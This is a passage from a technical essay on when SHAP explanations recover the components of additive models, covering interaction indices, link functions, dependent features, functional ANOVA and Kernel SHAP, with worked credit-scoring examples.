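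*SHAP Values of Additive Models* (2024), on Michael's and Christian's Blog, contains a stricter check. The bloggers made a dataset of 100 rows in which all three features come from the same variable: the variable itself, its logarithm, and an indicator that it exceeds 0.7. The correlations between the features ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. They fitted an additive regression with cubic terms and an ensemble of one-split trees, and explained each with two general-purpose algorithms and one specialised algorithm. In the Python version of the experiment, the SHAP values from the three algorithms agreed to within $10^{-12}$ for both models. (The R version of the tree comparison proves nothing, because a naming mistake makes it compare two empty objects.)

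The regression in the R version also shows that SHAP recovers the effect in the fitted model, even when that effect is wrong about the data. The formula behind the data gives the indicator an effect of 1. The fitted regression gave it a coefficient of 0.682815, almost a third too low, because cubic terms could not follow the sine wave that the bloggers had put into the data. The SHAP values for the indicator differed by exactly 0.682815 between the two groups.

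Mayer's example is closer to ordinary practice. It uses two boosted-tree models of final claim cost and 82,017 synthetic workers' compensation claims with ten features. In the first model, every tree had one split, and the SHAP plots ran parallel to the partial dependence plots. In the second, only accident date and the worker's sex had additive effects. Their SHAP plots still ran parallel to their partial dependence plots, while the other features' SHAP values scattered vertically because of interactions.

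Some software uses the theorem to avoid the game-theoretic calculation. *Additive SHAP*, a function for the statistical language R, extracts the terms of a fitted GAM and returns them as SHAP values. Its documentation mentions an assumption of independent features, which the interventional value function does not need. The function does not support models with interactions. The Python SHAP library has a similar explainer for GAMs, and its documentation warns that it gives incorrect answers for models with second- or third-order effects. For those models, the answers do not add up to the prediction.

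### Explanations with interaction terms

To recover a model with interactions, an explanation needs interaction terms too. Bordt and von Luxburg build theirs from the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. For a pair of features it is a weighted average, over all sets $T$ of other features, of

$$v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T),$$

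which is how much more the two features change the output together than they do separately. The index $\Delta_S$ extends this to any group $S$, and for a single feature it is the Shapley value. In terms of the Shapley-GAM it is

$$\Delta_S = \sum_{K \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus S} \frac{f_{S \cup K}}{1 + |K|}.$$

A pair's index contains the pair's own interaction, half of every three-way interaction that includes the pair, a third of every such four-way interaction, and so on.

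We cannot simply list the indices of all features and pairs as an explanation, because they count the same effects more than once. A feature's Shapley value already includes half of each of its pair interactions. The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg correct for this one order at a time. They start from the ordinary Shapley values at $n = 1$ and set

$$\Phi^n_S = \begin{cases} \Delta_S & \text{if } |S| = n, \\[4pt] \Phi^{n-1}_S + B_{n-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{\substack{K \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus S \\ |K| = n - |S|}} \Delta_{S \cup K} & \text{if } |S| < n. \end{cases}$$

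The $B_k$ are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence from number theory that begins $B_0 = 1$, $B_1 = -\tfrac12$, $B_2 = \tfrac16$, $B_3 = 0$, $B_4 = -\tfrac1{30}$. They are the coefficients that keep the explanation's total equal to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$ at every order. At $n = 2$, the rule subtracts half of each pair's index from both of its members:

$$\Phi^2_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}, \qquad \Phi^2_i = \phi_i - \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_{ij}.$$

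An explanation of order 2 corrects the misleading zero from the previous section, where income and savings had SHAP values of 0 and −1.7 and an interaction of −0.8. The attribution of income becomes $0 + \tfrac12 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, and that of savings becomes $-1.7 + 0.4 = -1.3$. These are the two main effects, and the explanation lists the interaction of −0.8 separately.

An order-2 explanation fails in the same way when the model has three-way interactions. Suppose that three features affect the score only through one interaction of all three, which raises a certain applicant's score by 6 points. Depending on its order, the explanation distributes these 6 points as follows:

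| Explanation | Each feature | Each pair | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | none | none |
| n-Shapley values, order 2 | −1 | 3 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor index, order 2 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Either index, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Every row adds up to 6, but only the last describes the model. The order-2 n-Shapley values even give each feature a negative effect of its own, when in fact it has none. (Bordt and von Luxburg's general formula for these weights contains a misprinted binomial coefficient. As printed, it would give each feature +0.5 and a total of 10.5. Recovery doesn't depend on the weights, so the theorem stands.)

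The Shapley-Taylor index in the table is an alternative from Mukund Sundararajan, Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal. It keeps all components below order $n$ as they are in the Shapley-GAM and divides each higher-order interaction equally among the groups of size $n$ inside it. A group of three features contains three pairs, so each pair gets 2 of the 6 points. The main effects are therefore correct even when the order is too low, but the pair terms contain all the error.

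Bordt and von Luxburg's Theorem 8 is the general recovery result. Let $f$ be a GAM of order $n$, and suppose that at least one of two conditions holds:

- the value function is interventional, or
- the value function is observational and the features are independent.

Then the n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and the Faith-Shap index, each computed at order $n$, equal the component functions of the Shapley-GAM. Higher-order explanations are also correct because their extra terms are zero.

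The proof has two steps. First, each of the three indices equals $f_S$ plus a weighted sum of components of order above $n$, with weights that differ between the indices. The second step is to show that a GAM of order $n$ has no such components in its Shapley-GAM, which makes the weights irrelevant.

For the second step, we write the model as the lender might have stored it, as a sum of functions $g_T$, each using only the features in a set $T$ of size at most $n$. Let $S$ be a set of more than $n$ features. The component $f_S$ is an alternating sum of the values $v(L)$ over the subsets $L$ of $S$, so each $g_T$ contributes an alternating sum of its own averages. Since $S$ is larger than $T$, it contains some feature $i$ that $g_T$ does not use. We pair each subset $L$ that lacks $i$ with $L \cup \{i\}$. The two have opposite signs in the sum, and $g_T$ has the same average for both because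 fixing a feature it does not use leaves its average unchanged. The paired terms therefore cancel for every $g_T$, so $f_S = 0$.

The cancellation explains why the two value functions need different conditions. Under the observational value function, learning an applicant's savings changes their expected income, so it can change the average of a function that uses only income. This can't happen if the features are independent, but without independence, recovery can fail even for a model of order 1.

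For models of order 2 or more, the explanation returns the components of the Shapley-GAM, which may differ from those the lender wrote down. If the lender had stored the previous section's function as a constant and a single pair term, an order-2 explanation would still return the main effects $x_1 - 0.6$ and $x_2 - 0.6$. To check the explanation against the stored model, the lender would first have to convert that model to Shapley-GAM form.

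### Models that are additive only before a link function

Many GAMs are additive only after a transformation, called the link function, is applied to the quantity they predict. A model of counts or costs is usually additive in the logarithm of the expected value, and a model of a yes-or-no event is usually additive in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The recovery theorem applies directly to the transformed quantity, but converting back to the original scale generally introduces interactions.

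Take two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be $2^{x_1} 3^{x_2}$. Its logarithm is $x_1 \log 2 + x_2 \log 3$, which has no interactions. The factor $2^{x_1}$ averages 1.5 and the factor $3^{x_2}$ averages 2, so the average output is 3. For a person with $x = (1,1)$, the output is 6 and the interventional components are

$$f_1 = 2 \times 2 - 3 = 1, \qquad f_2 = 1.5 \times 3 - 3 = 1.5, \qquad f_{12} = 6 - 4 - 4.5 + 3 = 0.5.$$

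The SHAP values are therefore 1.25 and 1.75. For a person with $x = (1,0)$, the interaction is −0.5 and the SHAP value of the first feature falls to 0.75. Both people have the same value of the first feature, so no function of that feature alone could give both attributions. On the log scale, the first feature's SHAP value is $\tfrac12 \log 2 \approx 0.35$ for both people.

An explanation of order 2 would recover the components in this example because there are only two features. With twenty features, a product like this generally has interactions of every order up to twenty. Recovering the components on the original scale would then take an explanation with about a million terms, even though the model is only twenty curves on the log scale.

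A SHAP plot therefore has to show which scale it uses. Mayer's insurance models use a log link, and the SHAP values match the partial dependence plots on the log scale. In the additive model, being female raises the logarithm of the expected cost by about 0.32, which multiplies the expected cost by $e^{0.32}$. This is an increase of about 38% whatever the other features are, so the increase in dollars varies from claim to claim.

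The choice of scale is harder for a lender that predicts defaults. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises one applicant's risk of default from 50% to 73%, but another's from 2% to about 5%. Both applicants get the same attribution on the log-odds scale, which reproduces the model faithfully but uses a unit few borrowers understand. Attributions on the probability scale differ between the two applicants and are easier to understand, but a feature's attributions no longer lie on a single curve when plotted against its value. I expect most lenders to want log-odds for checking the model and probabilities for talking to applicants, though the two scales can give different answers about which feature mattered most.

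Even where recovery fails, the form of these models can make their Shapley values easy to compute. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) covers models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products. These include GAMs with a log link, the odds in logistic regression, and the relative hazard in Cox survival models.

Their method replaces the sum over all subsets by a single integral. Imagine that the features arrive at independent random times between 0 and 1, which puts them in a random order. If feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, each of the others has already arrived with probability $t$. Let $u_j$ be the person's own factor for feature $j$ and $\tilde u_j$ the factor of a background row. Then, for that background row,

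$$\phi_i = (u_i - \tilde u_i) \int_0^1 \prod_{j \ne i} \bigl[(1-t)\,\tilde u_j + t\,u_j\bigr]\, dt,$$

and the interventional Shapley value is the average over the background rows. In the example, independence lets us use the average factors 1.5 and 2 instead of separate rows, which gives $(2 - 1.5) \int_0^1 [2(1-t) + 3t]\,dt = 0.5 \times 2.5 = 1.25$, as before.

The integrand is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $d - 1$, so Gauss-Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly from its values at about $d/2$ points. If a small error is acceptable, far fewer points can be enough, and Mohammadi and colleagues derive a bound that gives a sufficient number in advance. When they explained a Cox model with 396,065 features, using 30 background patients, the exact calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, between 41 and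 53 points were enough, and the calculation took 0.36 seconds. However, both calculations return Shapley values of the relative hazard, which mix main effects with interactions. An analyst could get the component functions from the logarithm of the hazard without integration.

### How hard it is to compute the exact values

For a GAM, the recovery formula computes SHAP values from only $g_j(x_j)$ and the average of $g_j$, but Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show in *Additive Models Explained* that this average can be hard to compute. They classify the problem by the values a feature can take, the type of function used for each component, and whether the output being explained is a numerical score or a yes-or-no decision. They consider only models without interactions.

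Their hard cases are #P-complete. The class #P consists of counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula, and computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves its hardest members in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows only as a power of the size of the problem. For SHAP, their results are:

| Possible values of a feature | Components | Explaining the score | Explaining the decision |
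|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed, short list | Any | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Any whole number in a range, or any real number | Splines | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Any whole number in a range, or any real number | Neural networks or boosted trees | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Bassan and colleagues define SHAP with the observational value function but assume independent features, so their results also apply to the interventional version. They further assume that one can sum or integrate the features' distributions in polynomial time.

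The results for scores follow from how hard it is to average one component. If a feature has ten possible values, we can evaluate the component at all ten. A spline consists of a few polynomial pieces, and we can integrate each piece with a formula. Neither method works in general for a neural network, because a deep network can have exponentially many pieces even with a single input, and a feature stored as a 64-bit number has too many values to try them all.

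The table's entry for boosted trees appears to be a mistake, unless the proof relies on a richer kind of tree than the one Bassan and colleagues define. Their trees use rules that compare the feature with a threshold. A sum of such trees on one feature is constant between neighbouring thresholds, and it has at most as many thresholds as the trees have splits. We can therefore evaluate the sum once per interval and weight each value by the interval's probability. The component is in effect a spline with flat pieces, which the table lists as an easy case.

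This computational hardness matters little in practice for scores. The #P-complete cases involve computing the exact average over a whole distribution. A lender can average over a background dataset instead, and with 1,000 rows that takes only 1,000 evaluations per component, whatever the component is.

Turning a score into a decision applies a step function, which acts like an extreme link function and creates interactions between features. Suppose a lender approves applicants only if two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, are both 1. The first feature's SHAP value is 3/8 for an applicant with both features and 1/8 for an applicant with only the first, so it depends on the second feature. The recovery formula therefore no longer applies, and computing SHAP values again requires the sum over all subsets of features.

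Bassan and colleagues give an algorithm that is fast enough to use for the special case where every feature has a short list of values and the model's coefficients are whole numbers of modest size. Many credit scorecards qualify because they award whole points and the total may have only a few hundred possible values. An algorithm can then add the features one at a time and keep track of how likely each total is, instead of going through each combination of features separately. Bassan and colleagues suggest that practitioners could round the coefficients of other GAMs to get the same benefit, though the explanation would then describe the rounded model.

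## What happens to the correspondence when features depend on one another?

Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem requires independent features for observational SHAP but not for interventional SHAP. Even a model that only adds two features together shows why.

Suppose that a lender's score is $f = x_1 + x_2$, where income $x_1$ and savings $x_2$ both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is $r$. Applicants with income $x_1$ have average savings of $r x_1$. If we know only the income, the observational value function is therefore $(1+r)x_1$, and if we know only the savings, it is $(1+r)x_2$. The alternating sum then gives

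$$f_1 = (1+r)\,x_1, \qquad f_2 = (1+r)\,x_2, \qquad f_{12} = -r\,(x_1 + x_2).$$

Half of the interaction goes to each feature, so the attribution of income is

$$\phi_1 = \left(1 + \tfrac{r}{2}\right) x_1 - \tfrac{r}{2}\, x_2.$$

This attribution depends on savings, although the model has no interactions. With $r = 0.5$, an applicant at $(1, -1)$ gets 1.5 for income, where interventional SHAP gives 1. An applicant at $(1, 1)$ has the same income but gets 1. Plotted against income, the attributions of many applicants form a cloud around a line of slope 1.125 instead of lying on a line of slope 1. A reader could mistake this scatter for a sign of interactions in the lender's formula.

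### Redundancy and synergy

When $r$ is positive, the interaction $-r(x_1 + x_2)$ corrects for double counting, as the +32 did in the linear credit score. For the applicant at $(1,1)$ with $r = 0.5$, the main effects are 1.5 each and add up to 3. The score is 2, so the interaction is $-1$.

Enouen and Liu call this kind of interaction redundant, because the two features carry overlapping information. They contrast it with synergy, where two features give more information together than they do separately. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ of two independent features with mean zero is synergistic, because knowing either feature alone leaves the expected score at zero.

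To tell the two kinds apart, Enouen and Liu use the covariance between the model's output and the interaction, counting a positive covariance as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. For $x_1 + x_2$ the covariance is $-2r(1+r)$, which is negative when $r$ is positive, as it should be. But when $r$ is negative, the covariance is positive, and the test labels a plain sum as synergistic. This label makes some sense, because with $r = -0.5$ applicants with high incomes tend to have low savings. Knowing only income, we expect the score to change by half as much as it would if income changed with savings fixed, so we learn a lot by seeing both. The test therefore describes how the information in the features combines in the population, which can differ from how the model combines the features.

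The sign also reflects only the larger of the two effects. Enouen and Liu give the example $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, for which the covariance is $1 - 4r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the features. The function contains the product $x_1x_2$ whatever the value of $r$, yet the test classifies the interaction as redundant when $|r| > 1/2$. Even then, adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ increases the explained variance by $1 - r^2$, which is positive unless the features determine each other.

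Their real-world example of redundancy is a dataset for predicting which of seven tree species covers a plot of land. Altitude and soil type are the two most important features, and they overlap heavily because alpine soils occur only at high altitudes. An additive model predicted the species correctly for 72.4% of plots, compared with 80.4% for an unrestricted neural network. If both models were trained equally well, the network must have learned joint effects that an additive model can't represent. Redundancy alone can't explain the gap, since an additive model can represent a sum like $x_1 + x_2$ however strongly the two features are correlated.

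### Which additive models observational SHAP recovers

Enouen and Liu state four theorems about the observational value function. They call the decomposition that this function determines "functional ANOVA", so in their terms $x_1 + x_2$ has an interaction whenever the features are correlated.

By their Theorem 1, SHAP succeeds on a class of functions exactly when no function in the class has interactions in this decomposition. Success means that a person can use SHAP values to answer every yes-or-no question about which function in the class the model is, such as whether the score rises with income. The person may change the applicant's features one at a time and compute new SHAP values at each step. If there are no interactions, these values trace out every component function, and the components add up to the model. Interactions add shares of the joint effects to these curves, so different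 models may produce the same curves. Theorem 2 extends the result to Faith-Shap explanations of order $k$, which succeed exactly when there are no interactions among more than $k$ features.

The "only if" half of Theorem 1 is too strong as stated. For example, a class could contain only $x_1x_2$ and $2x_1x_2$, with independent features of mean zero. Both functions are pure interactions, but SHAP distinguishes them because the SHAP values of one are twice those of the other. The proof in the appendix avoids such cases by assuming that the class contains at least all functions without interactions.

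By Theorem 3, every function without interactions in the observational decomposition is a GAM of order 1, but when features are correlated, some GAMs of order 1 have interactions in that decomposition. Theorem 4 generalizes this to order $k$.

If we know every feature of an additive model except $j$, the value function is the sum of the known curves, the model's constant and $\mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j) \mid \text{all other features}]$, where $g_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. Unless this expectation is the same for every applicant, the attribution of feature $j$ depends on the other features. If every combination of feature values can occur, observational SHAP therefore recovers an additive model if and only if, for each curve, the other features do not help predict its average height.

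This condition is very strict. If two features are normally distributed and correlated, only a flat curve meets it, so observational SHAP recovers only constant models of those features. Other kinds of dependence rule out fewer models. Suppose that savings, $x_2$, average zero at every income but vary more among the rich. Observational SHAP then recovers the model $f = x_2$, because income does not predict average savings.

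The same theorem undercuts some of Enouen and Liu's practical advice. They suggest trusting SHAP on a dataset if a GAM can match the black box's accuracy or predictions. A close match to the predictions would be reassuring for interventional SHAP. But they study observational SHAP, which fails to recover $x_1 + x_2$ even though that function is itself a GAM.

Enouen and Liu also present their work as solving the case of dependent features, which they say Bordt and von Luxburg left open. But the 2023 theorem already covered arbitrary dependence for the interventional value function, and Enouen and Liu concede elsewhere in the paper that it had settled what they call the algebraic side of the question. The open case was observational SHAP with dependent features, and their answer about recovery in that case is mostly negative. They do offer a way to train additive models to produce observational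 Shapley values, but this concerns approximation.

### Functional ANOVA and purification

Functional ANOVA is older than SHAP, and for dependent features the name often refers to a different decomposition. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) trace functional ANOVA to Wassily Hoeffding, who introduced it for independent variables in 1948. Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 extended it to dependent variables. Hooker's version requires each component $f_S$ to be uncorrelated with every function that uses only some of the features in $S$. The interaction between income and savings must therefore average zero among applicants with the same income and among applicants with the same savings, so it contains nothing that a function of one feature could express.

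Under Hooker's conditions, $x_1 + x_2$ has main effects $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction, unless the correlation is $\pm 1$. More generally, rewriting a function of the features in $S$ to meet the conditions creates components only for subsets of $S$, so a GAM of order $n$ never gains interactions of order above $n$. Hooker's decomposition therefore recovers additive models even when features are dependent, as the interventional decomposition does. The two can still disagree about models with interactions.

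Suppose a lender gives 16 points to applicants who own a home and have a savings plan, and no points to anyone else. A quarter of applicants own a home and a quarter have a savings plan. In one population the two are independent, so one applicant in 16 has both. In another, half of the home owners have a savings plan, so one in eight has both. The components are:

| Component | Independent, all three rules | Dependent, interventional | Dependent, observational | Dependent, Hooker |
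|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Main effect of having either one | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Main effect of lacking either one | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Interaction, has both | 9 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Interaction, has only one | −3 | −2 | −6 | −5 |
| Interaction, has neither | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The components in each column add up to the correct score for every applicant. For someone with both a home and a savings plan, the last column gives $2 + 4.5 + 4.5 + 5 = 16$. The lender's formula never changes, but the gap between the main effects of owning and not owning a home does. It is 4 points when the features are independent, and 4, 8 or 6 points when they are dependent, depending on the method. The observational gap is 8 because home owners have a 50% chance of also having a savings plan, while applicants without a home always score 0. The interventional gap stays at 4 because it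 uses the 25% chance of having a savings plan among all applicants.

This matters for glassbox models too. Training a GAM with pair terms may leave part of a main effect inside a pair term, which makes the model's plots misleading even though its predictions are right. In 2020, Benjamin Lengerich and colleagues proposed an algorithm called purification, which converts such a model to Hooker's form without changing its predictions.

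We can apply the procedure to the 16-point rule in the dependent population, starting with the whole rule in the interaction. Among home owners the interaction averages 8, because half of them have a savings plan. We move those 8 points into the main effect of owning a home, which leaves 8 in the interaction for home owners with a savings plan and −8 for those without one. Next we do the same for savings. The interaction now averages 4 among applicants with a savings plan, so moving that average leaves 4 for applicants with both. But after this second step the interaction no longer averages zero among home owners, so we have to repeat the procedure. After two full passes, the interaction for applicants with both is about 4.89, and with more passes it converges to the 5 in the table. (The main effects also have to average zero, so at the end we move their averages into the constant.) With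 independent features, the first pass gives the exact answer, 9.

Purification requires knowing how common each combination of features is. Enouen and Liu note that in practice it has been limited to models with two- or three-way terms.

### An exact decomposition for categorical features

Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit form of Hooker's decomposition for features with a finite number of categories. The last column of the table illustrates the idea. The interaction there is 5 for applicants with both a home and a savings plan, −5 for those with only one, and 1 for those with neither. An eighth of applicants have both, an eighth have only a home, an eighth have only a savings plan, and five eighths have neither. In each of these four groups, the interaction multiplied by the group's share of applicants is either 5/8 or −5/8.

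The interaction of two yes-or-no features always has this form: a fixed number, with alternating signs, divided by the share of applicants who have each combination of the features. When we average it over home owners, the shares cancel and the two terms sum to zero, which is Hooker's condition. We therefore have to find only one number for each pair. For features with more categories, Ferrere and colleagues build as many such functions as there are possible rows and find their coefficients by solving a system of linear equations. They put the practical limit for the exact calculation at about 10,000 possible rows.

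They tested the method on two datasets in which every combination is equally common, so the features are independent and all the decompositions should agree. Decomposing a random forest over 1,728 possible rows took half a second, and decomposing a neural network over 12,960 took 54 seconds. They report that the resulting Shapley values match Kernel SHAP. However, the largest mean squared difference for the random forest was about 0.029, which corresponds to a typical gap of 0.17 and is large if the output is a class probability. Some of this difference may come from error in Kernel SHAP, which they ran with only 200 background rows.

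For larger problems, they keep only the combinations that occur in the data and consider low-order components first. On a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's predictions almost perfectly with just 86 coefficients. For a network that classified poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, which makes sense because a single card gives very little information about a hand.

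When some combinations of feature values never occur, the decomposition is no longer unique. Suppose that nobody in the lender's data has a savings plan without owning a home. Every applicant in the data then gets the same score whether the model gives 16 points for having both or 16 points for having a savings plan. The effect could be either an interaction or a main effect, and the data can't be used to tell which. The algorithm picks the main effect because it tries simpler components first. Ferrere and colleagues point out that GAMs and other decompositions have the same problem.

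### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right value function depends on the purpose of the explanation. Interventional SHAP is true to the model because it credits only features that the model uses, while observational SHAP is true to the data because it spreads credit among features that carry the same information.

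They show the difference with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years, fitted to health survey data on 25,535 people. The model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gives BMI zero credit, while observational SHAP gives it some of the other features' credit because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. The same happens with the two-feature lender. If the score is income alone, $f = x_1$, observational SHAP gives savings $\frac{r}{2}x_2$ and income the remaining $x_1 - \frac{r}{2}x_2$.

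Chen and colleagues suggest that observational SHAP could reveal when a model without a protected feature still depends on it through proxies, though they concede that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same. Rudin's complaint about the analysis of COMPAS also applies here, since the lender's features may merely happen to be correlated with the protected one.

In their first application, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the population average in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The interventional ranking lowered the log-odds much more. This was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model, setting feature $i$ to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value, $\beta_i(x_i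 - \mu_i)$. The experiment illustrates what interventional SHAP measures, but it doesn't show that real applicants would benefit, because an applicant who raises their income will usually change other features, which the experiment held fixed.

Observational SHAP does better in the second application. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep one gene out of a correlated group. Ranking genes by observational Shapley values found more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional ones. Observational values could still credit a gene that the Lasso had dropped if it was correlated with one that the Lasso had kept, which is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test.

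But they also found that changing the model can give a similar benefit. Elastic Net, a related regression method, spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and interventional SHAP found more of the true genes with it than with the Lasso. I think this weakens the case for observational SHAP in biology, because researchers can use a model that shares credit among correlated features and then explain it faithfully.

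Observational SHAP is also harder to compute, since it requires the distribution of the unknown features given every possible set of known ones. Chen and colleagues derive an exact method for linear models with normally distributed features. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of features but is done only once, after which explaining each further applicant takes a few matrix multiplications. For other models and distributions, one must estimate the conditional averages, and errors in these estimates cause errors in the explanation.

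### Applicants who do not exist

The main objection to interventional SHAP is that it evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs. It combines some features of one applicant with the remaining features of another, which may produce a retired 19-year-old. The model's outputs for such inputs affect the explanations of its predictions for real applicants.

Suppose that two yes-or-no features always agree, so that half of all applicants have both and half have neither. The model gives a score of 1 to applicants with both features and 0 to applicants with neither. It would return 5 for an applicant with only the first feature and −3 for one with only the second, but no such applicants exist. Interventional SHAP then gives an applicant with both features 2.25 for the first and −1.75 for the second, although every real applicant scores either 0 or 1. Swapping the 5 and the −3 swaps the two attributions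 but changes no real applicant's score. Observational SHAP gives 0.25 to each feature in both cases.

A dishonest lender could exploit this. Hiabu and colleagues cite Dylan Slack and others, who showed in 2020 that a model's owner can use its behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide the importance of a protected feature. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that, when features are correlated, a local explanation is meaningful only if it lists all the interactions. But their own components come from the interventional value function, so they also depend on the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

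This problem affects additive models much less. An additive model scores unrealistic applicants by summing the same curves it uses for everyone else, so it has no separate behaviour for them. The recovery formula $g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)]$ also uses each curve only at values that real applicants have. The objection therefore applies mainly to models with interactions, where recovery by ordinary SHAP fails anyway.

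When features determine each other, no value function can produce explanations that both recover additive models and ignore unrealistic inputs. Suppose again that two features have the same value for every real applicant, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$. An explanation that recovers additive models must credit the first feature for $f = x_1$ and the second for $f = x_2$. But the two models differ only on applicants who do not exist, so an explanation based only on real applicants must be the same for both.

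In practice, most people have chosen recovery, though usually for other reasons. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) write in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* that the interventional value function "has proven dominant" in recent work and that the most commonly used software relies on it. They attribute this partly to its causal interpretation as the effect of setting some of the model's inputs to chosen values. They aim to explain the true relationship between features and outcomes instead of a particular model, so they have to assume that every recombined applicant could occur in the population. If there are no retired 19-year-olds, for example, they have no true average outcome to explain, even though a trained model would still return a score for one.

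## Is a Shapley explanation the best-fitting additive model?

For a single applicant, Shapley values give the best additive approximation of the value function, where each known feature contributes one fixed number to the sum. But this approximation is fitted to subsets of one person's features, while a lender fits a GAM to many people. The GAM that best approximates a black box across the population can therefore give the same applicant very different attributions.

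### A regression on subsets of features

Fix one applicant and treat every subset $S$ of the features as a data point. Its inputs are $d$ yes-or-no variables that record which features are known, and its output is $v(S)$. An additive model of these data assigns a number $\phi_i$ to each feature and predicts $v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise

$$\sum_{S \ne \emptyset,\,\{1,\dots,d\}} \mu(S)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \binom{d-2}{|S|-1}^{-1},$$

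subject to $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - v(\emptyset)$. The additive model is therefore exact when no features are known and when all are known, and it approximates everything in between. Enouen and Liu trace this characterisation to a 1988 paper by A. Charnes and three co-authors. Lundberg and Lee brought it into machine learning in 2017.

The applicant whose income seemed not to matter is a small test case. Revealing only income raised the output by 0.4, and revealing only savings lowered it by 1.3. These changes add up to −0.9, but the additive model's two numbers must add up to −1.7, the gap between the applicant's score and the average. Both single-feature sets have the same weight, so splitting the remaining −0.8 equally between the two features minimizes the squared error. This gives $0.4 - 0.4 = 0$ for income and $-1.3 - 0.4 = -1.7$ for savings, which are the Shapley values.

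To see why the weights work for any number of features, suppose we raise $\phi_i$ slightly and lower $\phi_j$ by the same amount. The total stays fixed, and so do the predictions for sets that contain both features or neither. At the best fit such a change cannot reduce the error, which leads to the condition

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{T \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\})}{\binom{d-2}{|T|}}.$$

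The right-hand side compares $i$ with $j$ as the next feature to join the same set $T$, and weights every size of $T$ equally. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the one for $i$ gives the same expression. The differences and the total determine all $d$ numbers, so the best fit and the Shapley values are the same.

With twenty features, a set of one feature has weight 1 and a set of ten has weight 1/48,620. There are far more sets of ten, but their combined weight is only 3.8, compared with 20 for the single features. The fit therefore depends most on the model's output when almost none or almost all of the features are known.

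The best-fitting additive model can still fit poorly. *Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) discusses value functions in which a group is worth only as much as its most valuable member, as when passengers share a taxi. If three passengers live along one road and would pay 10, 20 and 30 dollars travelling separately, their Shapley values are 3.33, 8.33 and 18.33. The additive model predicts a fare of 11.67 for the first two passengers together, who would actually pay 20. *Beyond Additivity* treats this as a violation of an assumption behind Shapley values and proposes learning an increasing transformation that makes the payoffs closer to additive, much as a link function does. But Shapley's axioms apply to any value function, and the least-squares result holds however large the errors are. The Shapley values are therefore still a good way to divide the 30-dollar fare, even though they poorly predict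 what two passengers would pay.

### Kernel SHAP

The regression has 1,048,574 data points for an applicant with twenty features, so Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, runs it on a sample. It draws $m$ subsets, choosing subset $S$ with probability $p(S)$ on each draw, and evaluates the value function on them. It then solves the same constrained regression with weights $\mu(S)/p(S)$. If the value function averages over 100 background rows, a sample of 2,000 subsets requires 200,000 evaluations of the model.

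Lundberg and Lee drew subsets in proportion to $\mu(S)$, so the weights cancel. *POLYSHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) instead uses a scheme from earlier work by Musco and Witter. This scheme first picks a size at random and then a subset of that size, and it guarantees a limit on how much worse the sampled fit can be than the full one.

For a GAM of order 1 under the interventional value function, the additive model passes through every data point, so any sample large enough to determine the coefficients gives the exact Shapley values. This is why Kernel SHAP closely reproduced the curves of trained GAMs in the earlier checks. When the model has interactions, the data points no longer lie on an additive function, so the estimates vary somewhat with the sample.

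### Fitting a GAM to the population instead

We can now compare the Shapley values with an ordinary GAM for the same applicant. The lender's score is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, the correlation between income and savings is 0.3, and we assume that the two are jointly normal. Adapting a calculation that Enouen and Liu carry out for a similar function, we find that the GAM with the smallest average squared error over the population is approximately

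$$0.6 + x_1 + 0.55\,(x_1^2 - 1) + x_2 + 0.55\,(x_2^2 - 1).$$

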